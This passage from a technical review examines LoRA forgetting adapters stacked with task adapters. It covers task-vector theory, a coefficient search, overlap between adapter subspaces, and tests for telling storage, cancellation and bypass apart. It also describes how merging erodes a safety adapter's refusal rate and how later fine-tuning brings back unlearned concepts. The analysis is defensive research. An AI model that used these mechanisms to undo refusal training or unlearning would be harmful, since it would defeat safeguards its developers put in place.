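In every case λ must also not be too large in either direction, because the error on task 1 grows with its absolute value.

These conditions come from the main term in the proof. As long as attention stays on the relevant tokens, the model's score is roughly 1 + λρ on task 1 and λ + ρ on task 2, and a task needs a score of about 1 to count as learned. With ρ = 0.5, a λ of 0.5 brings task 2 to 1, because Δ₁ already supplies the other half. Subtracting task 2 with λ = −1 lowers task 1 to 0.5, so forgetting an aligned task reduces performance on the task the developer wanted to keep. With ρ = −0.5, the same subtraction raises task 1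 to 1.5. The limit is of order 1/ρ² because the strength of attention to task 1's tokens varies with 1 + λρ², and if λ is too negative, the model stops attending to them.

These theorems fit a forgetting adapter less well than they first appear to, because their starting model has small random weights and knows neither task. When the tasks are unrelated, even λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning, since a model without Δ₂ never learns task 2. A forgetting adapter has to counteract knowledge that the base model already holds, and the theorems don't give the coefficient needed for that. As in the theorems, the usable range depends on how the forgotten material relates to the task.

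An experiment with images agrees with the theory in all three cases. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones in Colored-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green. They varied how colour correlated with parity to make pairs of tasks that were unrelated, aligned or opposed, then tried values of λ from −1 to 2. For unrelated tasks, the best value for unlearning was −0.6, which reduced accuracy on task 2 to 50 percent, the level of chance, and left task 1 at 95 percent. For aligned tasks, the best value was 0, and task 2 stayed at 91 percent, so nothing was forgotten. For opposed tasks, it was −1, and task 2 fell to 5 percent. A score that far below chance means the model still used the colour but gave the opposite answer, so it had not really forgotten the task.

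### Subtracting one Harry Potter book

Li and colleagues then tested subtraction on text, using Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on three books, the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. They also fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone to get that book's task vector. They subtracted this vector, scaled by coefficients up to 1, from the three-book model and measured Rouge-L, which scores how much of the original wording the model's text reproduces in the same order.

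How closely two tasks align was estimated by fine-tuning a model on each and taking the average cosine similarity of the two models' outputs after centring. The two Harry Potter books scored 0.498, and the first Harry Potter book and *Pride and Prejudice* scored 0.239. The table gives the percentage fall in Rouge-L at full subtraction.

| Model and vector | Harry Potter 1 (subtracted) | Harry Potter 2 | Pride and Prejudice |
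|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-1.5, full rank | 37.2 | 34.7 | 15.1 |
| Phi-1.5, LoRA of rank 32 | 35.5 | 24.1 | 13.8 |
| Phi-3-small (7 billion weights), LoRA | 55.6 | 52.3 | 20.7 |

In the Phi-3-small run, the printed scores for the second Harry Potter book fall from 0.2688 to 0.1563, or 42 percent, so the 52.3 percent figure may be an error. With either figure, the target's score falls most in all three rows, the aligned book's falls almost as much or somewhat less, and the less related book's falls least.

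On Phi-1.5, the low-rank vector hurt performance on the second Harry Potter book less than the full-rank vector did, while causing nearly as much forgetting. This result would favor adapters if it held up, but it is a single comparison without error bars. Li and colleagues also prove that, in the simplified model, a rank-1 version of each task vector works about as well as the full one, because each task has only one pattern. They expect real tasks to need more directions, though far fewer than the model's full width.

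This experiment used no task adapter, and the model was trained on all three books together. The drops on the other two books are therefore damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. A descendant that learned the second Harry Potter book from a task adapter could show a larger or smaller drop.

### Searching over both coefficients

An operator who has both adapters can choose fixed coefficients by testing combinations of s_F and s_T. The aim is to find the pair with the highest task score among those that keep forgotten behaviour below a ceiling c:

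maximise T(s_F, s_T) subject to F(s_F, s_T) ≤ c

where T is the score on task questions and F the score on forgotten questions. The search needs no training, only the two question sets from the four-way comparison. The invented table below continues the example from the first section, where both adapters at full weight scored 35 on forgotten questions and 62 on the task. Each cell gives the forgotten score and then the task score, and the weights are multiples of each adapter's own α/r.

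| | Task weight 0.5 | Task weight 0.75 | Task weight 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgetting weight 1 | 18 / 56 | 25 / 61 | 35 / 62 |
| Forgetting weight 1.25 | 13 / 54 | 17 / 59 | 24 / 60 |
| Forgetting weight 1.5 | 11 / 49 | 13 / 53 | 17 / 54 |

Suppose the ceiling is 20. If the operator leaves the task adapter at 1 and only turns up the forgetting adapter, the first setting that meets the ceiling has a task score of 54. Leaving the forgetting adapter at 1 and turning down the task adapter gives 56. Changing both gives 59, with the forgetting adapter at 1.25 and the task adapter at 0.75. This advantage comes from the numbers chosen for the example, but a search over one coefficient can never find a better setting than a search over both on the same grid.

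Li and colleagues ran this kind of search on Colored-MNIST, but without a limit on forgetting. They combined two task vectors to perform a third task that was aligned with the first and opposed to the second, trying every pair of coefficients from −2 to 3 in steps of 0.2. The best pair, 1.2 and −0.6, reached 91.7 percent accuracy. The first vector alone at a coefficient of 1 reached 88.1 percent, and fine-tuning directly on the third task reached 92.2 percent.

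When one of the updates is a forgetting adapter, the operator should also set a minimum score on the retain set. A forgetting weight above 1 goes beyond the strength used in training, and the task questions may not reveal the damage. The ceiling on the forgotten score also needs a margin for sampling error. With 200 questions, a score of 17 has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the true value could easily be above a ceiling of 20. Picking the best of many settings makes the winner look better than it is, and testing it on new questions corrects for that.

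An operator who has no retain or task questions can still search for a coefficient using forget-set accuracy alone, which Tang and colleagues report is enough to set theirs. They also use a rule of thumb that makes the coefficient smaller when fine-tuning changes the deepest layers' weights more. A fixed coefficient still applies to every input, including those unrelated to the forgotten material, which is the reason for letting it change with the input.

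### Why the next descendant may need different values

The simplest reason is size. If the next task adapter has twice the α/r or a larger BA, the old task weight gives it a larger share of the output. Rescaling by the norm corrects for that, but not for direction. In the two-dimensional example with a threshold of 0.25, the model keeps the fact suppressed as long as

s_F ≥ 0.75 + t · s_T

where t is the amount the task adapter adds to the fact's coordinate at a coefficient of 1. For the task adapter in that example, t is 0.3, so s_F must be at least 1.05. A different adapter of exactly the same size might have a t of 0.6, which requires 1.35, or −0.2, which requires only 0.55. An operator could use the highest value for all descendants, but most of them would then run a stronger forgetting adapter than they need.

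The task score can also respond differently from one task to another. When Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient in their merged language-inference adapters, accuracy hardly changed on RTE but changed a lot on MNLI, though the two tasks are very similar. Jeong and colleagues compared the adapter directions that mattered most when all tasks counted equally with those that mattered most when only one task counted, and found large differences across layers. Their result supports the concern about new descendants only indirectly, because they changed the priorities among a fixed set of adapters and never swapped in a new one.

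Some evidence suggests that tuned settings can be reused. Tang and colleagues tuned theirs on one group of image classes, then used them with minimal changes to forget other groups, and the results stayed consistent. But the rest of the model's job stayed much the same in those tests, whereas a shared forgetting adapter is combined with different tasks. It is safer to use the old coefficients as a starting point and repeat at least part of the search for each descendant, which takes far less computation than training a new forgetting adapter.

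### Setting the weights without labels

Repeating the search requires labelled task questions, which an operator who hosts other people's adapters may not have. Several recent merging methods need only unlabelled inputs. AdaMerging, which later methods use as a baseline, adjusts the merging weights to make the merged model's predictions as confident as possible, by minimising their entropy.

Jeong and colleagues refine this by giving every rank-1 piece of every adapter its own weight and letting the user decide how much each task counts. They merged eight image-classification adapters and expressed each result as a percentage of what the adapter achieved on its own. On average, adding the updates with one common coefficient kept 63.8 percent, AdaMerging kept 70.0 percent, and the better version of their method kept 76.3 percent. But on traffic signs their method kept only 43 percent, while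 a method that doesn't use entropy kept 75 percent.

Entropy has practical limits too. Lee, Jeong and Yoon, in *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, point out that it doesn't apply to tasks that predict a quantity, such as depth in an image, and that it gets expensive for long text because the model must compute it at every generated token. They use the adapter's A matrix instead. An input z can be split into a part that A reads and a part that A ignores, and the ignored share of its length is

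ω(z) = √(1 − zᵀAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Az / ‖z‖²)

In the two-dimensional example, the task adapter has a = (0.6, 0.8), so for the input (1, 0) the ignored share ω is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Lee and colleagues observed that ω falls during fine-tuning and that the model tends to answer inputs with a lower ω more accurately. Their method runs unlabelled inputs for each task through the merged model, averages ω over the last quarter of the transformer blocks, and adjusts each adapter's weight in each layer to reduce that average. The A matrices stay fixed, but adjusting the adapter weights in earlier layers changes the inputs to later layers.

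Both groups tested their methods on ordinary tasks, and either signal could be misleading with a forgetting adapter. If the unlabelled inputs include forgotten questions, minimising entropy would favour a lower s_F for an adapter like BLADE's and undo the forgetting. LUNE's false answers can have entropy as low as the true ones, so entropy may not distinguish them. The ignored share measures only how much of an input the forgetting adapter reads, so a low value doesn't prove that the model withholds the answer. An operator could still use one of these methods to set the task adapter's weights from unlabelled task inputs, then choose s_F by testing on the forget set, which the developer of the forgetting adapter must already have.

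## What overlap between the adapters predicts

Testing a new pair of adapters requires question sets and model runs, so an operator with hundreds of descendants would save a lot of work if the weights alone showed which pairs will interfere. The usual assumption that two adapters interfere when they use the same directions inside a layer is roughly right. The related assumption that they don't interfere when their directions are at right angles has done badly in experiments, and the two-dimensional example shows why.

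### Two kinds of overlap

The rows of an adapter's A matrix determine which input directions the adapter reads, and the columns of B determine which output directions it can write to. Two adapters can therefore overlap in their input directions, their output directions, or both.

If each adapter has a single direction, the overlap is the angle between the two directions. Adapters with several directions need *principal angles*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the smaller space runs out. If the columns of Q_F are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of A_F, and Q_T is built the same way from A_T, then the singular values of Q_FᵀQ_T are the cosines of the principal angles.

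O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, turn these cosines into one score by averaging their squares:

o = ‖Q_FᵀQ_T‖² / min(r_F, r_T)

A score of 0 means every direction in one space is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 means the smaller space lies entirely inside the larger. Applying the same formula to the columns of B gives the output overlap. In the two-dimensional example, the forgetting adapter has a = (1, 0) and the task adapter has a = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6, the angle is 53 degrees and the input overlap is 0.36. On the output side, the vectors (−1, 0) and (0.5, 1) give an overlap of 0.2.

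Real scores look tiny by comparison because random directions in a wide layer are almost perpendicular. The average score for two random subspaces is the larger rank divided by the layer's width, or about 0.004 for rank-16 adapters in a layer with 4,096 inputs, so a score of 0.05 would be more than ten times the chance level.

The score doesn't reflect size or sign. Tripling every entry of B_T leaves it unchanged. Changing the task adapter's b from (0.5, 1) to (−0.5, 1) also leaves it unchanged, even though the first b restores part of the fact and the second suppresses it further.

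The task adapter restores 0.3 of the fact on the forgotten input (1, 0), but if either the input overlap or the output overlap were zero, this layer would restore none of it there. With only input overlap, the task adapter would still respond to the forgotten input but would write in a different direction, which a later layer might turn into the answer. If only the outputs overlapped, the adapters would interfere with each other only on inputs that both respond to at least partly, which probably includes most real inputs.

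Papers on merging often use a single number instead, the inner product of the two updates, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals the trace of (B_FᵀB_T)(A_T·A_Fᵀ), so it is zero whenever either overlap, B_FᵀB_T or A_T·A_Fᵀ, is zero. Two adapters can therefore be orthogonal in this sense and still act on exactly the same inputs.

### How much real adapters overlap

In *LORASPACE*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) measured overlap across whole collections of public adapters. For each layer, they scaled every adapter's matrices to the same size, stacked the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and counted how many directions each stack needs to keep 99 percent of its total squared size. The *rank-fill ratio*, ρ, is the larger of the two counts, D, divided by the sum of the adapters' ranks. A ratio of 1 means that no two adapters share a direction.

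| Collection | Adapters | Sum of ranks | Directions needed | ρ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (A) | 11 | 784 | 446 | 0.57 |
| Images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (B) | 17 | 1,112 | 521 | 0.47 |
| Images, SDXL | 17 | 1,792 | 819 | 0.46 |
| Related language tasks, FLAN-T5 | 48 | 768 | 474 | 0.62 |
| Varied language tasks, LLaMA-2-7B | 48 | 384 | 368 | 0.96 |

The image adapters seem to overlap the most, in large part because SDXL's layers are only 640 or 1,280 wide and can't hold 1,792 independent directions. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues compared each collection with random adapters of the same shapes and the same internal spread of sizes. The SDXL collection needed 98 percent as many directions as its random counterpart, so its adapters were hardly more aligned than chance. A sample of the related language tasks needed only 70 percent as many, so those adapters were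 aligned beyond chance. The varied language tasks, which came from a benchmark designed for diversity, needed about as many directions as their random counterparts.

A forgetting adapter and a task adapter form a pair, and pairs overlap much less than larger collections. In the first image collection, random pairs had a ratio of about 0.95, compared with 0.57 for all eleven adapters. When Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues held out one SDXL adapter at a time, the directions of the other sixteen captured on average 30 percent of its squared size, which suggests that most of a newly published adapter lies in directions the existing ones don't cover.

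None of these collections included a forgetting adapter. The related language tasks suggest that overlap could be higher when the task is close to the forgotten material, such as when one adapter suppresses an old dosing guideline and the other writes clinical notes. The ratio could also miss overlap on one side. D is the larger of the two counts, so adapters that all read the same inputs but write to different outputs would score close to 1.

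### Forgetting adapters in separate subspaces

If overlap causes interference, a developer could train each new adapter in directions that earlier adapters don't use. Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues tried this with a long series of forgetting adapters in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026). They used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Each rank-4 adapter learned one class, so that subtracting the adapter would remove the class. All the adapters were in the final layer, which turns 64 features into a score for each class.

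The method keeps a projection matrix P, which starts as the identity and so lets every direction through. After training adapter k, the developer finds the main input directions of its update, collects them as the columns of U_k, and removes them:

P_k = P_{k−1} − U_k·U_kᵀ

The next adapter receives its inputs only through P_k throughout training, so it can't respond to directions that earlier adapters already use. Rahulamathavan and colleagues also describe training the adapter without this constraint and projecting it afterwards, but they warn that this can move the weights away from the trained solution.

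The table gives accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones. Before any forgetting, the model's accuracy was 60.39 percent.

| Forgetting adapters | Trained freely, coefficient 1 | Trained freely, coefficient 0.5 | Orthogonal, coefficient 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 48.78 / 0.00 | 56.23 / 5.60 | 58.02 / 33.80 |
| 10 | 37.58 / 1.20 | 51.89 / 13.80 | 57.19 / 48.40 |
| 20 | 25.19 / 0.25 | 45.30 / 10.35 | 58.23 / 48.00 |
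| 30 | 12.74 / 0.77 | 35.21 / 10.60 | 58.06 / 53.83 |

With thirty freely trained adapters, the classifier was nearly useless. With thirty orthogonal adapters, it scored 58.06 percent on the retained classes, which the paper presents as its main success, but it also scored 53.83 percent on the classes it was supposed to forget. If those classes started near the model's overall accuracy, thirty rounds of forgetting removed only 6 or 7 points. A model that forgets almost nothing will also do well on retained classes. The paper's comparison router, which switched adapters on depending on the input, scored 59.49 percent on the retained classes and 59.10 percent on the forgotten ones.

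Part of the trouble is limited space. Sixteen rank-4 adapters would fill all 64 input directions, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that the free space stops shrinking at around the sixteenth task, with about 23 dimensions left. A simple count of ranks doesn't explain that remainder. In a language model, a layer with 4,096 inputs could hold 256 rank-16 adapters before it filled up, so a single pair won't run out of space.

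The five-adapter row is more worrying for a pair. The fifth adapter could still use at least 48 of the 64 directions, yet accuracy on the forgotten classes was already 33.80 percent, compared with zero for adapters trained freely. The classifier probably recognises different classes through some of the same features, so once an earlier adapter uses those features, a later one can't suppress its own class through them. Halving the coefficient worked better with five adapters. It kept accuracy on the retained classes at 56.23 percent, less than 2 points below the orthogonal version, and cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 5.60 percent.

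This experiment didn't include a task adapter, and its single layer can't produce the interactions between layers described earlier. Still, the result suggests that forcing a task adapter to avoid the forgetting adapter's directions could hurt its performance, since the task might need those directions.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, apply a softer version to language models. They train one adapter on a succession of forgetting requests and add a penalty, ‖(Aᵗ⁻¹)ᵀAᵗ‖², for reusing the previous request's directions. In their equations, A is the factor that produces the output, which most papers call B. They therefore separate the directions the updates write to, while Rahulamathavan and colleagues separate the directions the updates read from, though both describe the result as orthogonal. Gao and colleagues also use a detector that sets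 how strongly the adapter is loaded for each input, so the good results of the whole system don't show how much the penalty contributes.

### A safety adapter next to task adapters

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) makes adapters nearly orthogonal without a penalty or a projection. It gives each adapter its own random A matrix, freezes that matrix, and trains only B. In a wide layer, two random A matrices respond to inputs along almost perpendicular directions, so the inner product of the two updates is close to zero.

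Their experiments are closer to the forgetting setting than most merging research, because one adapter was trained on safety data to make the model refuse harmful requests. They concatenated it with adapters for code, mathematics and language understanding on Llama-3-8B, all at rank 32, and gave each a weight of 0.4. The table shows each adapter's score alone and in the merged model. The safety score is the share of harmful requests refused, and the code score is the share of problems solved within ten attempts.

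| Ability | Ordinary LoRA | Frozen random A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety | 91.6 → 84.4 | 92.8 → 86.6 |
| Code | 50.8 → 22.3 | 63.2 → 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 → 57.8 | 63.2 → 55.8 |
| Language understanding | 87.1 → 85.0 | 87.3 → 83.2 |

Code improves a lot. But safety drops almost as much with the near-orthogonal adapters (6.2 points) as with ordinary ones (7.2 points), and the other two abilities lose slightly more with the near-orthogonal adapters. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the gain in safety is clearer, with a drop of 10.9 points with frozen random matrices and 16.3 without. Code loses only about a point there with ordinary LoRA, so orthogonality has hardly any interference to prevent.

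Each adapter runs at 0.4 of its trained strength, which could lower the refusal rate even if the other three adapters had no effect. Scoring the safety adapter alone at 0.4 would separate the effect of the lower weight from that of the other adapters. Zhang, You and colleagues conclude that merging is not enough where safety requirements are strict, and they recommend starting each task adapter's training from the safety adapter.

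A random A also probably offers limited protection. Because it isn't tuned to the task, it passes on average the same share of every input to B, including harmful requests. Only B can weaken the adapter's response to inputs outside its task, and training on the task data may not have taught it to do so. Although the two adapters are nearly orthogonal to each other, neither is orthogonal to the inputs that the other needs to handle.

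### Twenty facts in twenty adapters

O'Neill and colleagues tested orthogonality more directly by changing the overlap and holding the rest of the training fixed. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as the existence of a metal that melts when cooled. Each fact got a new rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices, and all the earlier adapters stayed frozen and active. By the end, the model was running twenty stacked adapters. In one version, training added the penalty

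λ · Σ ‖A_i·A_kᵀ‖²

where A_k belongs to the new adapter and the sum runs over every earlier adapter i and every adapted matrix.

The penalty reduced the average input overlap from 0.00760 to 0.00288. The researchers then asked the model questions that required it to apply the first nineteen facts or combine them with other knowledge. The model answered 44.4 percent correctly without the penalty and 46.7 percent with it. A third version, which merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, reached 45.6 percent. With three runs of each version, these differences are not evidence of a benefit.

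This may be because the penalty had little overlap to remove. Qwen3-4B's layers have 2,560 inputs, so two random rank-16 adapters would score about 0.006, and the adapters trained without the penalty were already close to that. Overlap between input directions was probably not what made the model lose earlier facts.

The training data mattered far more. In a separate experiment that merged each update before the next, the model kept 46 percent accuracy on earlier facts when every fact came with 24 varied examples, and 1 percent when training just repeated a statement of the fact. Switching the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how the earlier fact itself was trained had no clear effect. Update size may explain part of this, because the repeated statements moved the weights further and O'Neill and colleagues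 did not control for that.

When the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, 69 percent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. Yet the statement of the earlier fact typically kept about 69 percent of its gain in log-probability from training (the two figures match by coincidence). The later updates therefore seem to have changed the model's answers without erasing the earlier fact. This can happen even when two adapters have a low overlap score, because updates in perpendicular directions can still make different answers to the same question more likely.

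These adapters all added knowledge rather than suppressing it, so the findings apply mostly to the task adapter that runs with a forgetting adapter. How broadly the task adapter's training data made it respond could matter more than the angle between the two adapters' weights.

### How orthogonal adapters still interfere

In the two-dimensional example, changing the task adapter's a from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) makes it orthogonal to the forgetting adapter's a, which stays at (1, 0). The input overlap drops from 0.36 to zero. The task adapter now adds nothing on the forgotten input (1, 0), so the output with both adapters is (0, 0) and nothing is restored.

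Take the task input (0.6, 0.8). The forgetting adapter acts on the 0.6 component and adds (−0.6, 0). The output is (1.0, 1.6) with the task adapter alone and (0.4, 1.6) with both adapters. The first coordinate falls by more than half, even though the adapters are orthogonal and the input is unrelated to the forgotten fact. If the task needs that coordinate, performance on the task drops.

Rephrasing the forgotten question can also cause the task adapter to restore part of the fact again. Suppose the rephrasing changes the input to this layer to (0.8, 0.6). The forgetting adapter reads 0.8 and removes 0.8 from the first coordinate. The task adapter reads 0.6 and adds (0.3, 0.6), which puts back 0.3 of the fact, as much as before the change.

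When A_T·A_Fᵀ = 0, each adapter has zero output on inputs that lie entirely in the directions the other reads. But real inputs are mixtures, so a forgotten question has parts that the forgetting adapter does not read, and a task input may lie partly along the forgetting adapter's directions.

A same-layer score also misses interactions between layers. The earlier term F₂T₁x contains the product A_F·B_T, with A_F taken from the second layer and B_T from the first. This product depends on how much the task adapter's output directions in the first layer overlap with the forgetting adapter's input directions in the second, which neither the input overlap nor the output overlap within a layer measures.

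Making the adapters' outputs orthogonal has similar limits. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made them exactly orthogonal in the image generator SDXL. They trained one adapter for each of thirty visual concepts and combined the adapters in pairs. Each time a layer ran, their method randomly assigned each output coordinate to one of the two adapters, doubled that adapter's value there, and set the other's to zero. The two outputs never shared a nonzero coordinate, so their inner product was zero. As a control, they zeroed coordinates at the same rate but independently for each adapter, so both could be nonzero at the same coordinate.

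Across 1,740 comparisons, a panel of five people preferred ordinary addition to the orthogonal version 81.3 percent of the time when asked which image better represented both concepts. They also preferred it to the control 84.0 percent of the time, and the image-quality scores suggest that the random silencing caused damage, so the preference for ordinary addition may not be evidence against orthogonality itself. Comparing the orthogonal version with the control is fairer, and the panel split 52.7 to 47.3 between those two. Strict orthogonality gave no visible help in keeping the two concepts apart. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also suggest that some interactions between adapters improve an image. If so, removing them all would be a mistake.

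In the original two-dimensional example, the forgetting adapter adds −1 to the first coordinate of the input (1, 0), and the task adapter adds 0.3. Under this method, whichever adapter gets that coordinate has its update doubled. If the forgetting adapter gets it, the value falls from 1 to −1. If the task adapter gets it, the value rises to 1.6, fully restoring the forgotten fact. The average is 0.3, the same value ordinary stacking gives, so on average the method restores just as much of the fact even though the two adapters' outputs are always orthogonal.

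### Measuring the updates on real inputs

All these cases suggest that the data matters too, and Zhang and Zhou (2025) account for it in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*. If h₁ is a layer's input during task 1, adding task 2's adapter changes the layer's output by B₂A₂h₁. This shift is the interference, whatever the angle between the two adapters. Ideally it would be zero for every task-1 input. But when Zhang and Zhou collected such inputs from the language model RoBERTa-large, the inputs typically varied in as many directions as there were samples, so no adapter could make the shift zero for all of them.

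They settle for making the shift small. Before training task 2's adapter, they find the directions in which task 1's inputs have the least energy and use those as the starting rows of A₂. Freezing A₂ at these values hurt performance on task 2, so they let training adjust it. This method reduced interference but left a lot of it. With eight language tasks on RoBERTa-large, the average score of the summed adapters rose from 70.0 to 76.6, while the separate adapters averaged about 88. On T5-large the gain was smaller, from 53.0 to 55.8, and one task got much worse.

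An operator whose adapters have already been trained can't choose their starting rows, but can measure the shift. For an input x to a layer, let

u_F(x) = s_F·B_F·A_F·x and u_T(x) = s_T·B_T·A_T·x

be the two updates at the strength used in service. On forgotten questions, the ratio ‖u_T‖/‖u_F‖ shows how large the task adapter's update is beside the one that does the suppressing. On task inputs, ‖u_F‖/‖u_T‖ shows how much the forgetting adapter intrudes.

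| Task adapter's a | Input overlap | ‖u_T‖/‖u_F‖ on forgotten input (1, 0) | ‖u_F‖/‖u_T‖ on task input (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Making the adapters orthogonal removes the task adapter's update on the forgotten input, but it increases the relative size of the forgetting adapter's update on the task input. An overlap score of zero would not show this increase. The ratios of update sizes do, and they also account for the scaling coefficients and the size of B, which the overlap score does not include.

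These measures still ignore direction. To include it, the operator can compute −(u_T·u_F)/‖u_F‖², the share of the forgetting update that the task adapter cancels. In the original example, this share is 0.3 on the forgotten input, which equals the amount of the fact restored. A negative value means that the task adapter strengthens the suppression.

Both adapters should be active during the measurement, because each one changes the inputs to later layers. The forgotten questions should include paraphrases, since a single wording can miss the effect, as the input (1, 0) did. Averaging over a prompt can hide a large update at the one token where the model retrieves the fact, so the highest values are worth checking along with the mean. The measurement takes little extra computation, because a model that runs the adapters side by side already produces both updates.

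An operator can't determine from a ratio in one layer whether the final answer changes, since that also depends on how far the correct answer's score is below that of its closest competitor. The ratios are more useful for ranking descendants, so that the operator can run the four-way comparison first on the pairs with the largest updates on each other's inputs.

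## When a task adapter brings forgotten behaviour back

A task adapter can undo forgetting in three ways. Its training data may contain the forgotten content, so the adapter stores its own copy (*storage*). Its update may partly cancel the forgetting adapter's update, which weakens the suppression (*cancellation*). Or it may change the activations in earlier layers, so the forgetting adapter receives unfamiliar input and has little effect (*bypass*).

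The four-way comparison measures how much of the forgotten behaviour returns but doesn't identify the cause, which determines the remedy. Deleting examples from the task data helps if the task adapter has stored the behaviour, but not if it cancels or bypasses the forgetting adapter. Strengthening the forgetting adapter can outweigh a cancelling update but helps much less with bypass, because the forgetting adapter's response is then so weak that even doubling it has little effect.

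### Telling the three causes apart

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the forgetting adapter removes 1 from the coordinate that holds the fact, and the task adapter cancels part of that removal by adding 0.3 back.

Bypass needs at least two layers. Suppose the first layer outputs (1, 0), and the second adds the two coordinates to get the fact's score, which is 1. A forgetting adapter in the second layer subtracts the first coordinate, so the score falls to 0. Now suppose a task adapter, in the first layer only, adds (−0.6, 0.6), so the second layer receives (0.4, 0.6). Without the forgetting adapter the score is still 1, so the task adapter alone has no effect on the fact. With the forgetting adapter the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the task adapter has moved part of the information into a coordinate that the forgetting adapter doesn't subtract.

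An operator can separate these two cases by replaying the forgetting adapter's updates:

1. Run the forgotten questions, with their correct answers appended, through the base model with only the forgetting adapter. Record its update at every layer and token.
2. Run the same text with both adapters active, but use the recorded updates in place of the ones the forgetting adapter now produces.
3. Compare the probability of the correct answers with an ordinary run of both adapters.

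In the bypass example, the recorded update is −1, so replaying it brings the score back to 0. In the cancellation example, the forgetting adapter's update is (−1, 0) in both runs, so replaying it changes nothing and 0.3 of the fact remains. The answers are appended because the two runs must contain the same tokens. In a real network the result will usually be mixed, and it will be only approximate because the updates were recorded on slightly different activations.

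The replay doesn't rule out storage either, because in that case the task adapter supplies the answer itself. Storage can be tested as described earlier, by removing the forgotten content from the task data, retraining the task adapter and checking whether the restoration shrinks.

| Cause | Retrain without the forgotten content | Replay the forgetting updates |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Restoration falls | Restoration stays |
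| Cancellation | Restoration stays | Restoration stays |
| Bypass | Restoration stays | Restoration falls |

If neither test reduces the restoration, the cancelled share from the previous section, −(u_T·u_F)/‖u_F‖², can show whether the two updates oppose each other. A share near zero would mean that the task adapter makes the forgotten answer more likely through some other direction, which a later layer turns into the same words.

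### A first-order condition for restoration

All three causes lower the model's loss on the forgotten answers. Let L_F be the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answers to forgotten questions, θ_F the weights with the forgetting adapter active, and τ_T the task adapter's full update, scaling included. For a small update,

L_F(θ_F + τ_T) ≈ L_F(θ_F) + ⟨g, τ_T⟩, with g = ∇L_F(θ_F)

where ⟨g, τ_T⟩ is the inner product of the gradient and the update. The condition for restoration is that it is negative.

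In one adapted layer, let G be the part of g that belongs to the layer's weight matrix. The layer contributes

s_T · tr(B_Tᵀ·G·A_Tᵀ)

which equals the sum, over all tokens of the forgotten examples, of δᵀu_T(x). Here u_T(x) is the task adapter's update at that token, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The ratios in the previous section measured how large the update is. Multiplying by δ also accounts for how much the answer depends on that change.

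Because the gradient g doesn't depend on the task adapter, an operator can compute it once from the forget set, save the matrices G, and score every descendant with a few small matrix products. The operator could then use the scores to decide which of several hundred pairs to test first.

The loss must be the ordinary one on the correct answers, not the one that trained the forgetting adapter. BLADE's forget loss has no gradient once a prediction is uncertain enough, so every task adapter would get a score of zero. The operator must also compute g with the forgetting adapter active. In the bypass example, the task adapter changes the fact's score on the base model by (1, 1)·(−0.6, 0.6) = 0, so it would look harmless. With the forgetting adapter active, the score depends only on the second coordinate, and the change is (0, 1)·(−0.6, 0.6) = 0.6.

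Expanding g around the base weights θ₀ shows where the difference comes from:

⟨g, τ_T⟩ ≈ ⟨∇L_F(θ₀), τ_T⟩ + τ_Fᵀ·H·τ_T

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss. The first term is the task adapter's effect on the plain base model, and the second is its interaction with the forgetting adapter.

The first-order estimate becomes less accurate as updates grow. Suppose the model outputs the fact with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4(z − 0.25))), where z is the coordinate that holds the fact. With the forgetting adapter alone, z is 0, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss is −2.92, so adding 0.3 to z should lower the loss by 0.88. The actual drop is 0.72, and the probability rises to 55 percent. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size here, but it may be further off for a real adapter, which changes many layers at once.

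### Fine-tuning a model that has already unlearned

The studies below don't add two separately trained adapters. Their developers made a model forget something and then fine-tuned that model on ordinary data, so the task update was trained on the already unlearned model. After one small gradient step of size η on a task loss L_T, the forget loss changes by about

−η⟨∇L_F(θ_F), ∇L_T(θ_F)⟩

The forgotten behaviour starts to return if the two gradients point in similar directions. A task adapter trained on the untouched base follows the gradients of L_T from θ₀ instead.

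Unlearning usually damages something besides its target, and later training repairs that damage. If the same weights cause both the damage and the forgetting, repairing the damage can also bring back the forgotten behaviour. A task adapter trained on the intact base model has no such damage to repair, but it can still accidentally cancel or bypass the forgetting adapter.

### Concept resurgence in image models

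In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. In one test, each method erased a hundred celebrities. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 images of ten other celebrities, asked it for portraits of the erased ones, and measured how often a face classifier recognised the right person. A similar test erased automobiles, ships and birds. The table shows recognition scores for the erased concepts before and after fine-tuning, from 0 to 1.

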